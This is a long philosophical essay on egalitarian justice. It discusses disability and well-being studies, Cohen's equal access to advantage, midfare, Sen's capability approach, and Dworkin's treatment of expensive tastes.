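Larger studies also find that most disabled people are satisfied with their lives, though less satisfied on average than other people. Mehnert and colleagues (1990) found that over two-thirds of disabled people were satisfied, but that they were more than four times as likely as others to be dissatisfied. The share who were very or somewhat satisfied fell with severity, from 86 per cent of those with slight disabilities to 80 per cent for moderate, 61 per cent for somewhat severe and 49 per cent for very severe disabilities.

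Studies that follow the same people over time are better at showing what a disability changes. Richard Lucas (2007) used two long-running household surveys, one German and one British. In the German survey, which measured life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, people who acquired a mild disability became only slightly less satisfied. Those with moderate or severe disabilities became much less satisfied, and their satisfaction did not recover over the following five years. After Lucas adjusted for changes in employment and income, disabled people's satisfaction was still half a standard deviation below its starting level.

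Other researchers using the same surveys have reached somewhat different conclusions. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found slightly more adaptation than Lucas did, but severe disability still brought a lasting loss. In Powdthavee's 2009 study, people who had been seriously disabled for at least four years averaged 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint. Ricardo Pagán-Rodríguez (2012) found no statistically significant difference between people's satisfaction before they became disabled and five years afterwards. He is the only researcher in Hiller's review to find this. He used the same German survey as Lucas, so the disagreement probably comes from how they selected and analysed the data.

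The averages also combine very different conditions. Hiller reports in *How Disability Affects Well-being* (Blog of the APA, 2025) that people with spinal cord injuries have a substantially lower quality of life on average than people with schizophrenia. Adults born with cerebral palsy or spina bifida, however, have about as much well-being as non-disabled adults. Contented disabled people are therefore fairly common, especially among those disabled from birth.

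These results weaken the reply about proxies. If about half of people with very severe disabilities are satisfied with their lives, disability is a rough guide to low welfare, and anyone who cares only about welfare has some reason to check whether a disabled person's welfare is in fact low. But the surveys don't show that people can do without wheelchairs. Many participants presumably had the equipment they needed, which may be part of why they were satisfied. Uppal (2006), one of the studies in Hiller's review, concluded that more assistive devices would increase disabled people's well-being. Welfare is therefore a good reason to provide most wheelchairs, and the philosophical dispute is about the people for whom it is not.

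### Adaptation and outsiders' mistakes

Non-disabled people tend to think that disabled people's lives are much worse than disabled people report. The sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger called this "the disability paradox" in 1999. It is separate from adaptation, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a woman rates her life at 8 out of 10 before an injury, 5 a year later and 6 five years later, and a stranger then guesses 3. She has adapted by 1 point and has a lasting loss of 2. The stranger is wrong by 3 points, and would have been wrong by 2 even if she had not adapted at all. Evidence that outsiders underestimate disabled people's well-being doesn't show that disability leaves well-being unchanged, although people sometimes cite it as if it did.

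Adaptation covers several processes, and how much each improves a life depends on the account of welfare. A newly disabled person may learn new skills, which can make life better on any account. The person may also take up goals that are easier to reach, which raises preference satisfaction, or get used to something unpleasant, which makes it less unpleasant. On an objective list account, easier goals and habituation improve a life only so far as enjoyment or satisfaction is on the list.

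The argument against welfare does not require treating disabled people's happiness as a delusion. Some philosophers conclude that contented disabled people are like the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach must be sour. Sen's man with low aspirations might fit this description, but the man with the jolly disposition does not, and neither does Tim, whose cheerfulness is not an adaptation.

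The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to treating disabled people's contentment as a sign of distorted preferences. Whether disability makes people worse off is in dispute, so we cannot dismiss disabled people's reports that they are doing well by assuming that it does. We would need independent evidence that their preferences are distorted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that any test for distorted preferences should apply equally to people who have moved abroad, married or had children, since they adapt too.

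### Whether the example assumes that disability is bad

Disability scholars have a more basic complaint about the example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice*, theorists of justice have only recently begun to treat disability as more than "a convenient example of disadvantage". Cohen uses Tim as such an example, treating paralysis as a misfortune and assuming that egalitarians propose compensation "for the disability as such", without asking whether disabled people see it that way.

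Barnes holds that physical disability is a "mere difference". According to Andrić and Wündisch's summary in *Is It Bad to Be Disabled?*, she thinks disability does not by itself make people worse off on balance, and any overall negative effect arises only because society fails to treat disabled people as it should. Hiller thinks the evidence counts against this. For instance, pain and poor sleep account for much of the lower well-being of people with multiple sclerosis, and prejudice can hardly be the whole cause of those. But he agrees that disability is neutral or even good for many individuals, and Barnes allows that it can be bad for some, depending on what else is true of them. Their disagreement is mostly about averages, so resolving it would not show whether Tim's disability is bad for him.

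If Tim's disability isn't bad for him, there may be nothing to compensate, but he can still have a claim to a wheelchair. *Disability and Justice* compares the cost of access for disabled people with the cost of adding women's toilets to workplaces that employers had built only for men. The toilets accommodate a difference that the original designers ignored, rather than compensating women for a deficiency. Similarly, a town that provides pavements and staircases for people who walk can provide ramps and wheelchairs for people who don't. A woman whose workplace has no toilet for her has a complaint even if she cheerfully puts up with it, and Tim has the same kind of complaint if he has no wheelchair.

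The claim might also rest on equal standing. If Tim cannot get into the polling station or the town hall, he cannot take part in public life as others do, however happy he is at home. That kind of reason counts in Anderson's democratic equality, and Sen's list of basic capabilities includes the power to take part in the life of the community. Wolff argues that egalitarian theory has suffered from being out of step with social policy on disability. The example of Tim shows one way in which it has, because Cohen discusses who should get a wheelchair, but a wheelchair is of little use to someone whose home can be reached only by stairs.

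None of this shows that welfare is the whole measure, because if Tim's claim rests on accommodation or equal standing, it still does not rest on how happy he is or could be. The objection does threaten Cohen's further conclusion that we should count disability as a shortage of resources, since the example works just as well for someone who denies that Tim is short of anything.

The choice between these grounds has practical consequences. *Luck Egalitarianism and Disability Elimination* discusses the worry that luck egalitarians must favour eliminating disability. Shlomi Segall, a luck egalitarian, holds that equality of opportunity calls for removing all unchosen disadvantages, including disability. Suppose a safe operation would enable Tim to walk and would cost less than a wheelchair, but he is happy as he is and declines it. Under Cohen's rule about disadvantages that people can now overcome,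 Tim can ask others to pay for the operation, but he seems to lose his claim to the wheelchair. An egalitarian who cares only whether Tim is able to get around might agree, since the operation would make him able to. Tim has a much better case for the wheelchair if he is asking to take part in his town's life as an equal, because other people do not have to change their bodies in order to vote.

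## Cohen's access to advantage: counting resources and welfare together

If Tiny Tim should have a wheelchair no matter how happy he is, equality cannot be a matter of welfare alone. Cohen argues that welfare is still part of it. He describes a man with two misfortunes that together pose problems for both welfare and resource measures.

The man has paralysed legs and needs an expensive wheelchair, to which he has the same claim as Tim. Cohen supposes that he is especially good at moving his arms, but suffers severe muscle pain afterwards. An expensive medicine would prevent the pain, and Cohen is sure that egalitarians would want him to have that too, even if it cost as much as the wheelchair.

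People who want to equalize welfare can justify the medicine, because severe pain makes almost anyone's life worse. But they can justify the wheelchair only if the man would have less welfare, or worse chances of welfare, without it. People who want to equalize resources can justify the wheelchair if they follow Dworkin in counting physical powers as resources, but they seem to have no reason to pay for the medicine, because the man can do more with his arms than the average person can.

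### Difficulty and cost

The argument about the arms relies on a distinction between two ways something can be hard to do. It can be difficult, because it strains a person's abilities, or costly, because the person loses something by doing it. Cohen would find it easy but costly to write someone a cheque for £500. Carrying a passenger to Heathrow airport on the back of his bicycle would be extremely difficult but would cost him nothing, because he has a free day and loves that kind of challenge. At the extreme, a difficult thing is impossible and a costly thing is unbearable.

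For the man in the example, moving his arms is costly but not difficult. Fear of the pain could make it difficult, since people are sometimes too frightened to do what they are physically able to do. Cohen rules this out by supposing that the man is psychologically robust and that, when he coolly decides a movement is not worth the pain, he could still easily make it. A complete list of his powers would therefore show nothing wrong with his arms.

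In real life, difficulty and cost usually come together. Arthritis, for example, makes movement both harder and painful. Nicholas (1995), in *The Role of Welfare in an Egalitarian Metric*, separates the two by imagining one medicine that reduces the swelling and restores skill, and another that relieves the pain. A patient who takes only the first can type and tie her shoes as quickly as anyone, but it still hurts. Cohen thinks it would be incoherent for an egalitarian to care about the difficulty and not about the pain.

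### Is freedom from pain a resource?

A defender of equality of resources could reply that the man does lack the capacity to move his arms without pain. Cohen agrees, and accepts that this may be the reason for helping him. But nobody can explain why this incapacity matters without mentioning the pain, so anyone who compensates the man for it is responding to his poor opportunity for welfare and calling it a lack of resources. The same argument would count any unhappiness that a person cannot escape as a lack of resources. A gloomy man, for instance, lacks the capacity to be cheerful. If that counts as a shortage of resources, equality of resources is no longer a rival to equal opportunity for welfare.

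Nicholas thinks a follower of Dworkin has a better reply. Dworkin would compensate people for an unwanted craving that interferes with their plans, and he would set the amount by asking how much insurance people would have bought against it. Pain also interferes with plans, and most people would presumably insure against arthritis. The man could then have his medicine because of what the pain keeps him from doing, without anyone needing to consider how it feels.

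This reply works for the case as Cohen describes it, because the man sometimes keeps his arms still when other people would move theirs. But some pain does not interfere with what people do. Nicholas gives the example of women who want children and have them despite the nausea and pain of pregnancy. He thinks they would have a claim to a medicine that could remove the discomfort. The claim holds even though many of these women chose to become pregnant, because they did not choose for pregnancy to hurt, and men can become fathers without the pain.

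A smaller example avoids the question of choice. Suppose a man's arms ache for an hour every evening while he listens to the radio, but the ache changes none of his plans. It would be strange to offer him medicine only if the ache made him miss the programme.

Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, defends Dworkin differently, by applying the envy test more widely. The man with painful arms would rather have other people's painless arms. If the test covers everything people regard as beneficial, not just their capacities to do things, he envies others and can claim the medicine without anyone having to measure how much he or anyone else enjoys life.

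The envy test and a measure of enjoyment can give different results. A monk might value the ache in his arms as a spiritual discipline and be unwilling to exchange his arms for anyone else's. He may enjoy life less than other people do, but he does not envy them, so he has no claim under the envy test. Clayton still concedes much of what Cohen set out to prove, since he allows that a man with excellent powers and a fair share of goods may be owed something because he is in pain. Cohen's example succeeds against any measure that counts only goods and powers, but it leaves open whether an egalitarian who takes pain into account should compare people's levels of welfare or find out what they envy.

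### People who feel the cold

Cohen also gives the everyday example of poor people in Britain who are cold in winter. One reason to help them with their electricity bills is that cold stops people from doing things, but another is that it is unpleasant. Some people need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to be as comfortable as others are without them. In Dworkin's terms they have an expensive taste for warmth, so equality of resources gives them nothing extra.

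Nicholas objects that this example mixes discomfort with poverty, and poverty alone is enough to make egalitarians want to help. He also considers people who are as wealthy as others but live in a colder part of the country, and points out that a defender of equality of resources can say they lack a resource, heat.

We can remove both complications by imagining two neighbours with the same pension and identical flats. The first is comfortable at 17 degrees and spends 600 a year on heating. The second is comfortable only at 21 degrees, which would cost 900. Suppose both spend 600, so that they have the same goods, and that they can also do all the same things. The second is still uncomfortable all winter. Nobody chooses how easily they feel the cold, and the second neighbour's claim has the same basis as a claim to relief from severe pain, though it is much weaker.

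### Involuntary disadvantage

The man cannot help having paralysed legs or painful arms, and Cohen thinks this is why egalitarians would compensate him for both. He concludes that the purpose of egalitarianism is to eliminate "involuntary disadvantage". Anything that raises people's welfare is to that extent an advantage to them, but something can be an advantage without raising their welfare, as Tim's wheelchair might be. Cohen is not entirely happy with the word "advantage", because it often means being ahead of a competitor. In his sense, clean water is an advantage to people even if everyone has it.

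A disadvantage is involuntary if it does not appropriately reflect choices that the person has made, is making or would make. Cohen included choices that a person *would* make because of an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. A believer's religion makes him feel guilty, and Scanlon finds it odd to treat this guilt as bad luck for which other people should compensate him. The believer may have grown up in his religion and never chosen it. But he thinks he ought to feel guilty and would not choose to be rid of the feeling, so Cohen agrees that it is not bad luck. For the same reason, the monk who values the ache in his arms has no claim to compensation. This exception covers only burdens that are part of the commitment itself. A poor believer who cannot afford a pilgrimage would be glad if the fare were lower, so he can still ask for help with it.

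To decide whether justice, as opposed to charity, requires helping someone with a disadvantage, Cohen asks two questions: could the person have avoided it, and could they overcome it now? Suppose that three people have the same painful arms:

- A climber brought the condition on herself by training in a way that she knew would damage her muscles. She could have avoided it, so she has no claim to compensation on grounds of equality, though others may help her out of charity.
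- A clerk was born with the condition, but a course of physiotherapy would cure it. He can ask others to pay for the course. If he would rather not take it, he cannot expect money to make up for the pain, unless the course would cost more than the money.
- A teacher was born with the condition and has no way to overcome it, so she has a claim to compensation.

Cohen warns that the answers will not always be so simple, but he thinks these are always the right questions.

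Equal results can also be unjust on this view. Suppose the teacher and a colleague with healthy arms have the same income and welfare, but only because she works every weekend while he takes life easy. Cohen would call that equality unjust because the colleague had much better access to advantage. Still, Cohen thinks severe disadvantage is a fairly reliable sign of unequal access.

Albertsen, in *The Luck Egalitarianism of G.A. Cohen*, points to a 2004 essay in which Cohen explains that when he calls a disadvantage unjust, he means only that the world is less than fully just while the disadvantage exists. Whether a state should correct it is a further question, which also depends on other values.

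### Jude and the bullfights

Cohen tests his view against its rivals using Dworkin's character Jude, who has "cheap expensive tastes". Suppose that most people need 100 units of resources to reach an average level of welfare. Jude has very modest desires and needs only 50. Then he reads Hemingway and cultivates a desire to watch bullfights. He now needs 75, because he has to travel to Spain. The new taste is expensive compared with his old ones but cheap compared with other people's, and he could have avoided it without much sacrifice.

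If Jude's welfare is proportional to his resources, the three measures have these results:

| | Jude's resources | His welfare with the new taste |
|---|---|---|
| Equality of resources | 100 | 133 |
| Equal opportunity for welfare | 50 | 67 |
| Equal access to advantage, as Cohen applies it | At least 75 but under 100 | At least 100 but under 133 |

Under equality of resources, Jude gets the same as everyone else, whatever his tastes. Cohen thinks it is reasonable to expect him to accept somewhat less, because he gets more welfare than most people from the same resources.

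Equal opportunity for welfare leaves Jude with 50 units, since that was enough for average welfare until he chose to want more. This assumes that other people could have made their own lives more expensive just as easily. Jude then has half as many resources as other people and two-thirds of their welfare. Cohen sees no clear injustice in letting him have the money for Spain, because with 75 units he would have the same welfare as other people and still have fewer resources.

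Cohen thinks it looks wrong for someone to have very few resources, even with decent welfare, or very low welfare, even with decent resources. A measure that counts only resources or only welfare cannot explain both reactions.

But Jude chose his new taste. He could have avoided needing the extra 25 units, which is the test in Cohen's first question, so it is not obvious why he should get them. The best answer is that 50 units was too little in the first place. Before he read Hemingway, it gave him average welfare but only half the usual resources, so he was already behind on a measure that counts both.

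How far behind he was depends on how much each part counts. Suppose a person's advantage is a weighted average, with a weight of *w* on resources and 1 − *w* on welfare. Other people have 100 of each, so their advantage is 100. With his original tastes, Jude got 2 units of welfare from each unit of resources, so if he has *R* units of resources, he is level with the others when

*w*R + (1 − *w*)2R = 100

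which means that

R = 100 / (2 − *w*)

| Weight on resources | Resources that make Jude level with others |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 1/2 | 67 |
| 2/3 | 75 |
| 1 | 100 |

If resources and welfare count equally, Jude should have had 67 units all along. If he then gets no compensation for his new taste, his welfare ends up at 89, and he has fewer resources and less welfare than other people. Resources must make up at least two-thirds of advantage for him to have 75 units without being compensated for a taste he chose.

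Cohen does not say what the weights are, and how anyone could set them is a separate problem. With suitable weights, his view can support any figure from 50 to 100, the entire range between its two rivals. Its success with Jude is therefore weak evidence for it. Cohen himself says in a note that he is not comfortable with this success, because it exploits "to the hilt" a feature of his theory that he regards as suspect.

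A supporter of equal opportunity for welfare could also deny that Jude ever lacked anything. With 50 units his life was as good as anyone else's, and it is not clear why he would have needed more. One reply is that more resources would have left him free to change his mind, as he later did. This is a good reason to care about Jude's options, but a decision tree can include lives in which his tastes change, so the reply does not show that resources matter apart from the lives they make possible.

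### A theory or a list of intuitions?

Advantage has a suspect feature, which Cohen calls its "unlovely heterogeneity." It includes both resources and welfare, which are very different, and each of these is itself varied. Poverty and physical weakness are both shortages of resources but are not much alike, and the same is true of despondency and failure to achieve one's aims, which are both shortages of welfare. Cohen admits that he cannot say systematically what counts as an advantage, partly because he has not thought hard enough about it. To criticize the other measures, he needs only the judgements that freedom from pain is a form of welfare and that freedom from disability, considered in itself, is not.

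Cohen hopes that someone will find a more fundamental currency that explains why both the wheelchair and the medicine matter. He suggests that until then his view may be only a "semitheory", because it stays so close to the intuitions that led him to it.

Cohen thinks that deciding what counts as an advantage, and how large it is, requires an objective assessment, so asking people what they want cannot fill the gap on its own. Clayton sees a drawback in any measure that lists goods this way, because some people will question the value of something on the list. Under the envy test, people can cite whatever they think they lack, so there is no list.

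Robeyns agrees with Cohen that justice must take account of pain, but finds that the content of "advantage" never became clear. She is less troubled than he is by its untidiness. When Cohen considers the objection that his emphasis on choice may entangle political philosophy in the problem of free will, he answers that this would be "just tough luck" and no reason to stop following the argument. Robeyns suggests that he could have said the same about his measure. If the most plausible measure has several unlike parts that make people hard to compare, that is no reason to reject it, because simplicity is irrelevant to the truth about justice.

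This is a good answer to the complaint that the list is ugly, but it does not help when the list doesn't settle who is worse off. If one person has less of something on the list than another and no more of anything else, we can say who is worse off without weighting the items. The neighbour who feels the cold has the same resources as the other neighbour and less welfare. The man with two misfortunes has weaker legs and more pain than most people, and his skilful arms hardly make up for that. But Tim has more welfare than others and less mobility, and Jude originally had average welfare from an unusually small income if he received only 50 units. Cohen's list is compatible with his intuitions about what Tim and Jude should get, but does not imply them.

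How much this matters depends partly on what a theory of justice is for. Robeyns notes that some philosophers want a theory to guide action from the start, whereas Cohen thought it a mistake to shape fundamental principles to the demands of practice. On his view, a principle can be correct even if no official could apply it. But even with complete information about Jude's resources and welfare, which we have because we invented the numbers, we cannot say what his fair share is until someone supplies the weights.

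The political philosopher David Miller argues that access to advantage was never Cohen's considered view of justice. He thinks the debate with Dworkin led Cohen to look for the best way of combining equality with responsibility, which need not be the best account of equality. He also points out that Cohen later worried about large inequalities that damage a community even though they result from people's choices. Albertsen replies that the 1989 article is explicitly about the fundamental aim of egalitarians. He also cites a 1994 essay in which Cohen proposes that everyone's life should contain roughly similar amounts of "amenity and burden", and refers readers to the 1989 article for a more precise statement. This evidence is persuasive, since Cohen could think an inequality just and still regret what it does to a community. "Amenity and burden" covers both poverty and pain, but the phrase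 provides no way to weigh one against the other.

Cohen's view also includes no test for whether the list of what counts as advantage is complete. He counts resources because of the wheelchair and welfare because of the medicine, and another example might require a third item. For instance, if Tim needs his wheelchair to take part in public life as an equal, equal standing may belong on the list, perhaps in place of resources. Another candidate is midfare, which is neither a stock of goods nor the welfare people get from them.

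## Midfare: what goods do for people

Suppose two sisters get the same amount of lentils every week. If one of them has intestinal parasites, the same food will leave her less well nourished than the other. Curing the parasites would remove this difference, but one sister might still love lentils while the other can hardly swallow them. People can be equal in the food they have, the nourishment it gives them or the satisfaction they take in it without being equal in the other two.

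Cohen introduced the term "midfare" in *Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods, and Capabilities*, which first appeared in 1990 and became the opening chapter of *The Quality of Life* (1993), a volume from UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's institute for development economics. He chose the name because midfare lies midway between goods and utility, and defined it as what goods do to or for human beings, apart from the utility they yield. "Utility" here covers both enjoyment and preference satisfaction, since both depend on how people react to their condition or what they think of it. Nourishment is an example of midfare, because a child gets the same vitamins from her dinner whether she enjoys it or hates it.

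Cohen credits Sen with discovering this middle ground and finds it amazing that earlier writers had largely neglected it. He objects to Sen's name for it.

### Two meanings of "capability"

Cohen had already objected in 1989 that Sen used "capability" both for what people can do and for the broader category of what goods do to them. He thought the word fit only the first.

When a man puts on a coat, for example, he does something with it, and the coat then does something for him by keeping him warm. If a friend had laid the coat over him while he slept, he would have been just as warm without exercising any ability.

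Sen uses "capability" more broadly than most people do, to include external means and opportunity as well as personal ability. A strong swimmer stranded in a desert is capable of swimming in the ordinary sense but not in Sen's, because there is no water. Cohen accepts this broader sense, but it still doesn't cover the man asleep on the bench, who is warm without having been able to do anything about it.

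Cohen's main example is babies, who can't nourish themselves. Food does more for them than give them pleasure, and their pleasure isn't the only reason we think they should have it. The nourishment they get from being fed is therefore neither utility nor the use of a capability. Adults can also benefit this way. A nutrient drip can nourish an unconscious patient, who does nothing and may feel nothing. If a health authority gets rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria, people in the region stop catching it, even if they have never heard of the programme.

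The malaria case is less clear-cut than the other two. The political philosopher Jessica Begon (2015) points out in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* that people in a malarial region may be able to protect themselves with nets and drugs, while people in a region without malaria could catch it by travelling. Where people live therefore does not fully determine whether they can avoid the disease. But many people cannot afford nets, drugs or travel, and for them the authority's work determines whether they can avoid it.

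Begon divides midfare into three kinds of thing:

- abilities that goods give people, whether or not they use them, such as being able to cook a meal;
- valuable activities and conditions that people achieve by using those abilities, such as the nourishment they get from a meal they cooked;
- valuable conditions that people receive without taking part, such as the baby's nourishment.

Capability is thus one part of midfare, and Sen's other term, "functioning", covers more of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives being well nourished as an example of a functioning, so the baby's nourishment is one too, even though the baby did not bring it about. An evaluation that includes both functionings and capabilities can therefore cover everything on Begon's list, and Cohen's complaint is then mainly about terminology. But the complaint is substantive if capability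 alone is the measure of advantage, because a baby has very little capability however well its parents feed it.

### The charge of athleticism

Cohen thought Sen's choice of words reflected a mistaken picture of a good life. If capability and its exercise are what make people well off, a benefit counts only if people are free to achieve it and do achieve it for themselves. Cohen called this view "athletic" and objected that people get many benefits they "do not literally succeed in getting". *Capability and freedom* (Pettit, 2001) compares the people in this picture to health-conscious holidaymakers who get up early to walk and swim, and never lounge in the sun.

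Sen replied that he had never intended any athleticism, and that words like "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen. Pettit agrees that nothing in Sen's position commits him to it. Sen thinks that choosing actively is an important part of living freely, but that people are also freer when things they value come about without any action of theirs. He therefore says that getting rid of malaria increases people's capability. The lives open to them are better, even though they don't have more options, since they can no longer choose to live in a malarial area.

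This reply answers the charge but stretches the idea of freedom. Cohen (1994), in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World*, distinguishes two valuable things about successfully exercising freedom: the world is as I want it, and I made it so. Someone who benefits from a malaria programme they knew nothing about has only the first, and it seems odd to call that freedom. Begon agrees. She also criticizes an example in which Sen treats two disabled women as equally able to go out, although one relies on volunteers who always help her from goodwill and the other has servants who must obey her. Begon objects that the volunteers might stop coming, and that a woman who has to keep their goodwill does not control her own movements.

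The baby is a harder case for Sen's reply than malaria is. Adults who benefit from a malaria programme would presumably have chosen it, so in some sense the result respects their will. But a newborn has no view about nourishment, so if Sen said that feeding it increases its freedom, he could mean only that its condition has improved, and "capability" would then be another name for midfare.

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti defends Sen differently. She argues that a functioning makes people's lives better only if they endorse it, and that people are most likely to endorse what they have chosen freely, with the option of going without. By endorsement she means only that the functioning is not forced on them. Begon objects that this definition would allow brainwashing or hypnosis, which can make people go along with things without any force. The argument also makes freedom valuable only as a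 means to endorsement, so Olsaretti's reason for giving people a choice would disappear if a government found a more reliable way to get them to accept what is good for them.

### Control as an aim of policy

Cohen seems to leave capability theorists with two bad options: saying that people benefit only from what they achieve themselves, or calling people free when they have no control over what happens. Begon thinks they can avoid both by treating capability as a goal for governments instead of an account of what makes a life go well. She accepts that people benefit from things they had no part in bringing about. But she thinks a government should respect people as able to run their own lives, and so should give them control over the central parts of their lives. Cohen had said that it sometimes doesn't matter much whether people bring about a result themselves, but Begon replies that it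 matters a great deal when a government is involved.

Begon's idea of control is less strenuous than "athletic" suggests. An unconscious patient has control over her treatment if doctors give her what she would prefer because she would prefer it. A drip could therefore meet this standard, but only if the patient's wishes would have made a difference. For the same reason, people have the capability to be nourished only if they can also choose to fast.

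The control must also not depend on someone else's favour. Begon takes an example from Pettit in which a benevolent ruler pays for his country's hospitals and schools. As long as he can withdraw them, his subjects lack the capability for health, even if they are healthy. Begon goes further than Pettit and says that something would still be missing if the ruler handed the hospitals over to an independent body, because his subjects had no say in whether to have hospitals.

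Malaria raises a difficulty for this view, because residents cannot each control whether their district has mosquitoes. Begon proposes that the people affected decide by a vote in which everyone's preferences count equally. On her view, being free of malaria is not itself a capability, but it helps people to have the capability for good health, so they have reason to vote for it. Each voter has very little influence on the result, but Begon answers that the point of voting is respect. She argues that being outvoted is not an insult, whereas a government that acts for people's good without consulting them insults even those who would have agreed.

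She thinks collective decisions should leave individuals room to control the central areas of their own lives, which limits what a majority may decide. Suppose a vaccine protects against a serious but rarely fatal disease, and works only if most people have it. If it has no side effects, she thinks a majority may make it compulsory. If it would make about half the people who take it infertile, a majority probably may not, because compulsion would take away some people's control over whether they have children.

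Begon shows that control is a coherent aim for public policy, and one that many people will find attractive, but it does not follow that control is the right measure of advantage. Suppose a village votes by 60 to 40 against spraying for mosquitoes, and a woman who voted for spraying catches malaria. The village has treated her as an equal, but she is ill and did nothing to deserve it. Begon could say that the vote was illegitimate because it left the minority with too little control over their health, as she says about a vote to have no public health service. That would give the woman a claim, but it would not help explain the claim of a baby in the same village, who has no vote and no plans to respect. The baby should have protection because malaria would harm it. Begon allows that this kind of benefit contributes to well-being, and she doesn't decide whether capability theorists should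 count well-being as well as control, so her argument does not undermine Cohen's main point about passive benefits.

### Fasting and starving

Sen also objected that midfare cannot distinguish a rich person who is fasting from a poor person who is starving. The two may be equally undernourished, but only the rich person could choose to eat. Sen has often used this comparison to explain why we need to know what people can do as well as what condition they are in.

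Begon finds the objection uncharitable, because Cohen includes abilities in midfare. The table applies her three parts of midfare to nourishment.

| | Able to feed themselves | Well nourished by their own activity | Well nourished without taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult eating normally | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rich person fasting | Yes | No | No |
| Poor person starving | No | No | No |
| Baby whose parents feed it | No | No | Yes |
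| Unconscious patient on a drip | No | No | Yes |

If we looked only at how well nourished people are, we would group the rich person with the starving person, and if we looked only at what they are able to do, we would group the starving person with the baby and the patient. Midfare includes all three columns, so it distinguishes these cases, and Begon is right that the objection fails against Cohen's definition. The objection does work against anyone who uses "midfare" to mean only a person's physical condition, which is an easy mistake because nourishment is the standard example.

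### Why equal midfare is not Cohen's principle

Midfare is one kind of thing we can count when we ask how well off people are. Cohen did not propose it as a new answer to the question of what people should have equal amounts of. His principle for deciding which inequalities are unjust was still equal access to advantage. In 1993 he explained that the principle's main concern is "an agent not lacking an urgent desideratum through no fault of his own", rather than capability itself. A desideratum is something worth having, and many of the most urgent ones, such as nourishment and health, are forms of midfare.

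This wording explains why Cohen can easily accept passive benefits. If people who are able to get enough food go without it, the lack is their own fault. The patient on the drip does not lack nourishment at all. A person can therefore satisfy the principle either by being able to get something or by simply having it. Cohen had already stipulated in 1989 that people have access to whatever they actually have.

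Equal access to advantage also gives Cohen a second answer to Sen's comparison. Even if midfare were only physical condition, the principle would treat the two hungry people differently, because the rich person chose to go hungry and the poor person did not. A government that aimed only to equalize people's physical condition would have equal reason to send food to both.

### Could midfare replace the mixed list?

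Midfare is an obvious candidate for the more fundamental currency that Cohen hoped for in 1989, and it explains well why resources matter. Tiny Tim's wheelchair matters because it enables him to get around, which is midfare whether or not it makes him happier. Money also gives people abilities before they spend it. When Jude had only 50 units of resources, he could not have afforded a trip to Spain, and he lacked that ability even before he wanted to go. Midfare includes such abilities, so we can count their absence without treating money as valuable in itself, the mistake Sen called fetishism.

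Midfare does less well at accounting for welfare. The man with painful arms can already move them better than most people, and the medicine he needs would stop them hurting. If relief from pain is a form of utility, as it is when welfare means enjoyment, midfare leaves it out by definition. The medicine also changes the condition of his muscles, which could be counted as midfare, but nobody would pay for an expensive medicine to change muscles that worked well and didn't hurt. Cohen had rejected a similar attempt to count freedom from pain as a resource, because the pain was the whole reason for helping the man. The pensioner who is uncomfortable at 17 degrees raises the same problem if the cold does him no physical harm and doesn't stop him from doing anything.

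Widening the definition of midfare to include relief from pain and discomfort would leave no clear reason to exclude relief from gloom, or any other improvement in how people feel. Midfare would then include the enjoyment it was meant to come before. On Cohen's own definition, midfare can replace resources on his list, but it cannot replace welfare.

The shorter list would still be mixed, because midfare itself includes both people's abilities and the conditions they are in. Suppose a council can deliver meals to 100 undernourished, housebound people, which would leave all of them well nourished. For the same money, it could adapt the kitchens of 80 of them so that they can cook, but only 60 would cook regularly enough to become well nourished. Adapting the kitchens would give 80 people an ability they lacked, but 40 fewer people would be well nourished. It therefore does more good overall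 if being able to cook counts for more than half as much as being well nourished, and Cohen's definition of midfare does not specify whether it counts for that much.

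## Which disadvantages people must bear themselves

Whatever a measure counts, it needs a rule for which shortfalls people must bear themselves. Arneson, Cohen and Dworkin all think there are some. Dworkin holds people responsible for what they want, and compensates them for lacking the means or powers to get it. Cohen distinguishes choice from bad luck instead, so he holds people responsible for their choices but compensates them for bad luck in their tastes as well as their powers. Arneson counts only welfare, but his rule is close to Cohen's because he also asks whether a shortfall came from voluntary choice or negligence.

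### Claret, fishing and photography

*Philosophical Review*'s review of *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), a book about Dworkin's theory, cites his formula that distribution should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". People who choose more profitable work may end up richer than others, but nobody should be poorer for having been born with less talent. *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* (Knight, 2005) quotes the principle behind the formula, that "people should pay the price of the life they lead". The price of a person's life is what other people give up so that the person can lead it.

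Dworkin's best-known example is Louis, who needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Louis deliberately cultivated this taste because he thought it would make his life better. Dworkin and Cohen both refuse him extra money, Dworkin because Louis is asking for more than his fair share of resources, and Cohen because Louis chose to need more.

Dworkin thought that nobody could appeal to Louis's choice without relying on an idea of fair shares, and that this idea leads to equality of resources. Cohen replies that shares could be fair when they give people equal opportunity for welfare. Louis had that opportunity and made his welfare more expensive. Cohen doesn't criticize him for this, since people can have all sorts of reasons to develop an expensive taste, but he denies that others should pay for it.

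The two lines lead to different conclusions about Paul, who loves photography, and Fred, who loves fishing. Fishing is cheap enough for Fred to enjoy it often, but Paul cannot afford photography, and his life is much less pleasant as a result. By Dworkin's envy test they are equal, because Paul could go fishing as easily as Fred. But Paul hates fishing and could not have helped hating it, so Cohen would subsidize his photography, much as towns subsidize leisure centres. Cohen's view therefore leaves less to market prices than Dworkin's.

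| | The person did not choose it | The person chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive taste | Paul: Cohen pays, Dworkin does not | Louis: neither pays |
| Weak powers | Someone born with paralysed legs: both pay | Someone who recklessly let their powers waste away: Cohen does not pay, Dworkin's line alone would |

The main dispute is about Paul's case. The last entry shows less disagreement than it seems to, because Dworkin could treat the wasted powers as bad option luck and deny compensation for them.

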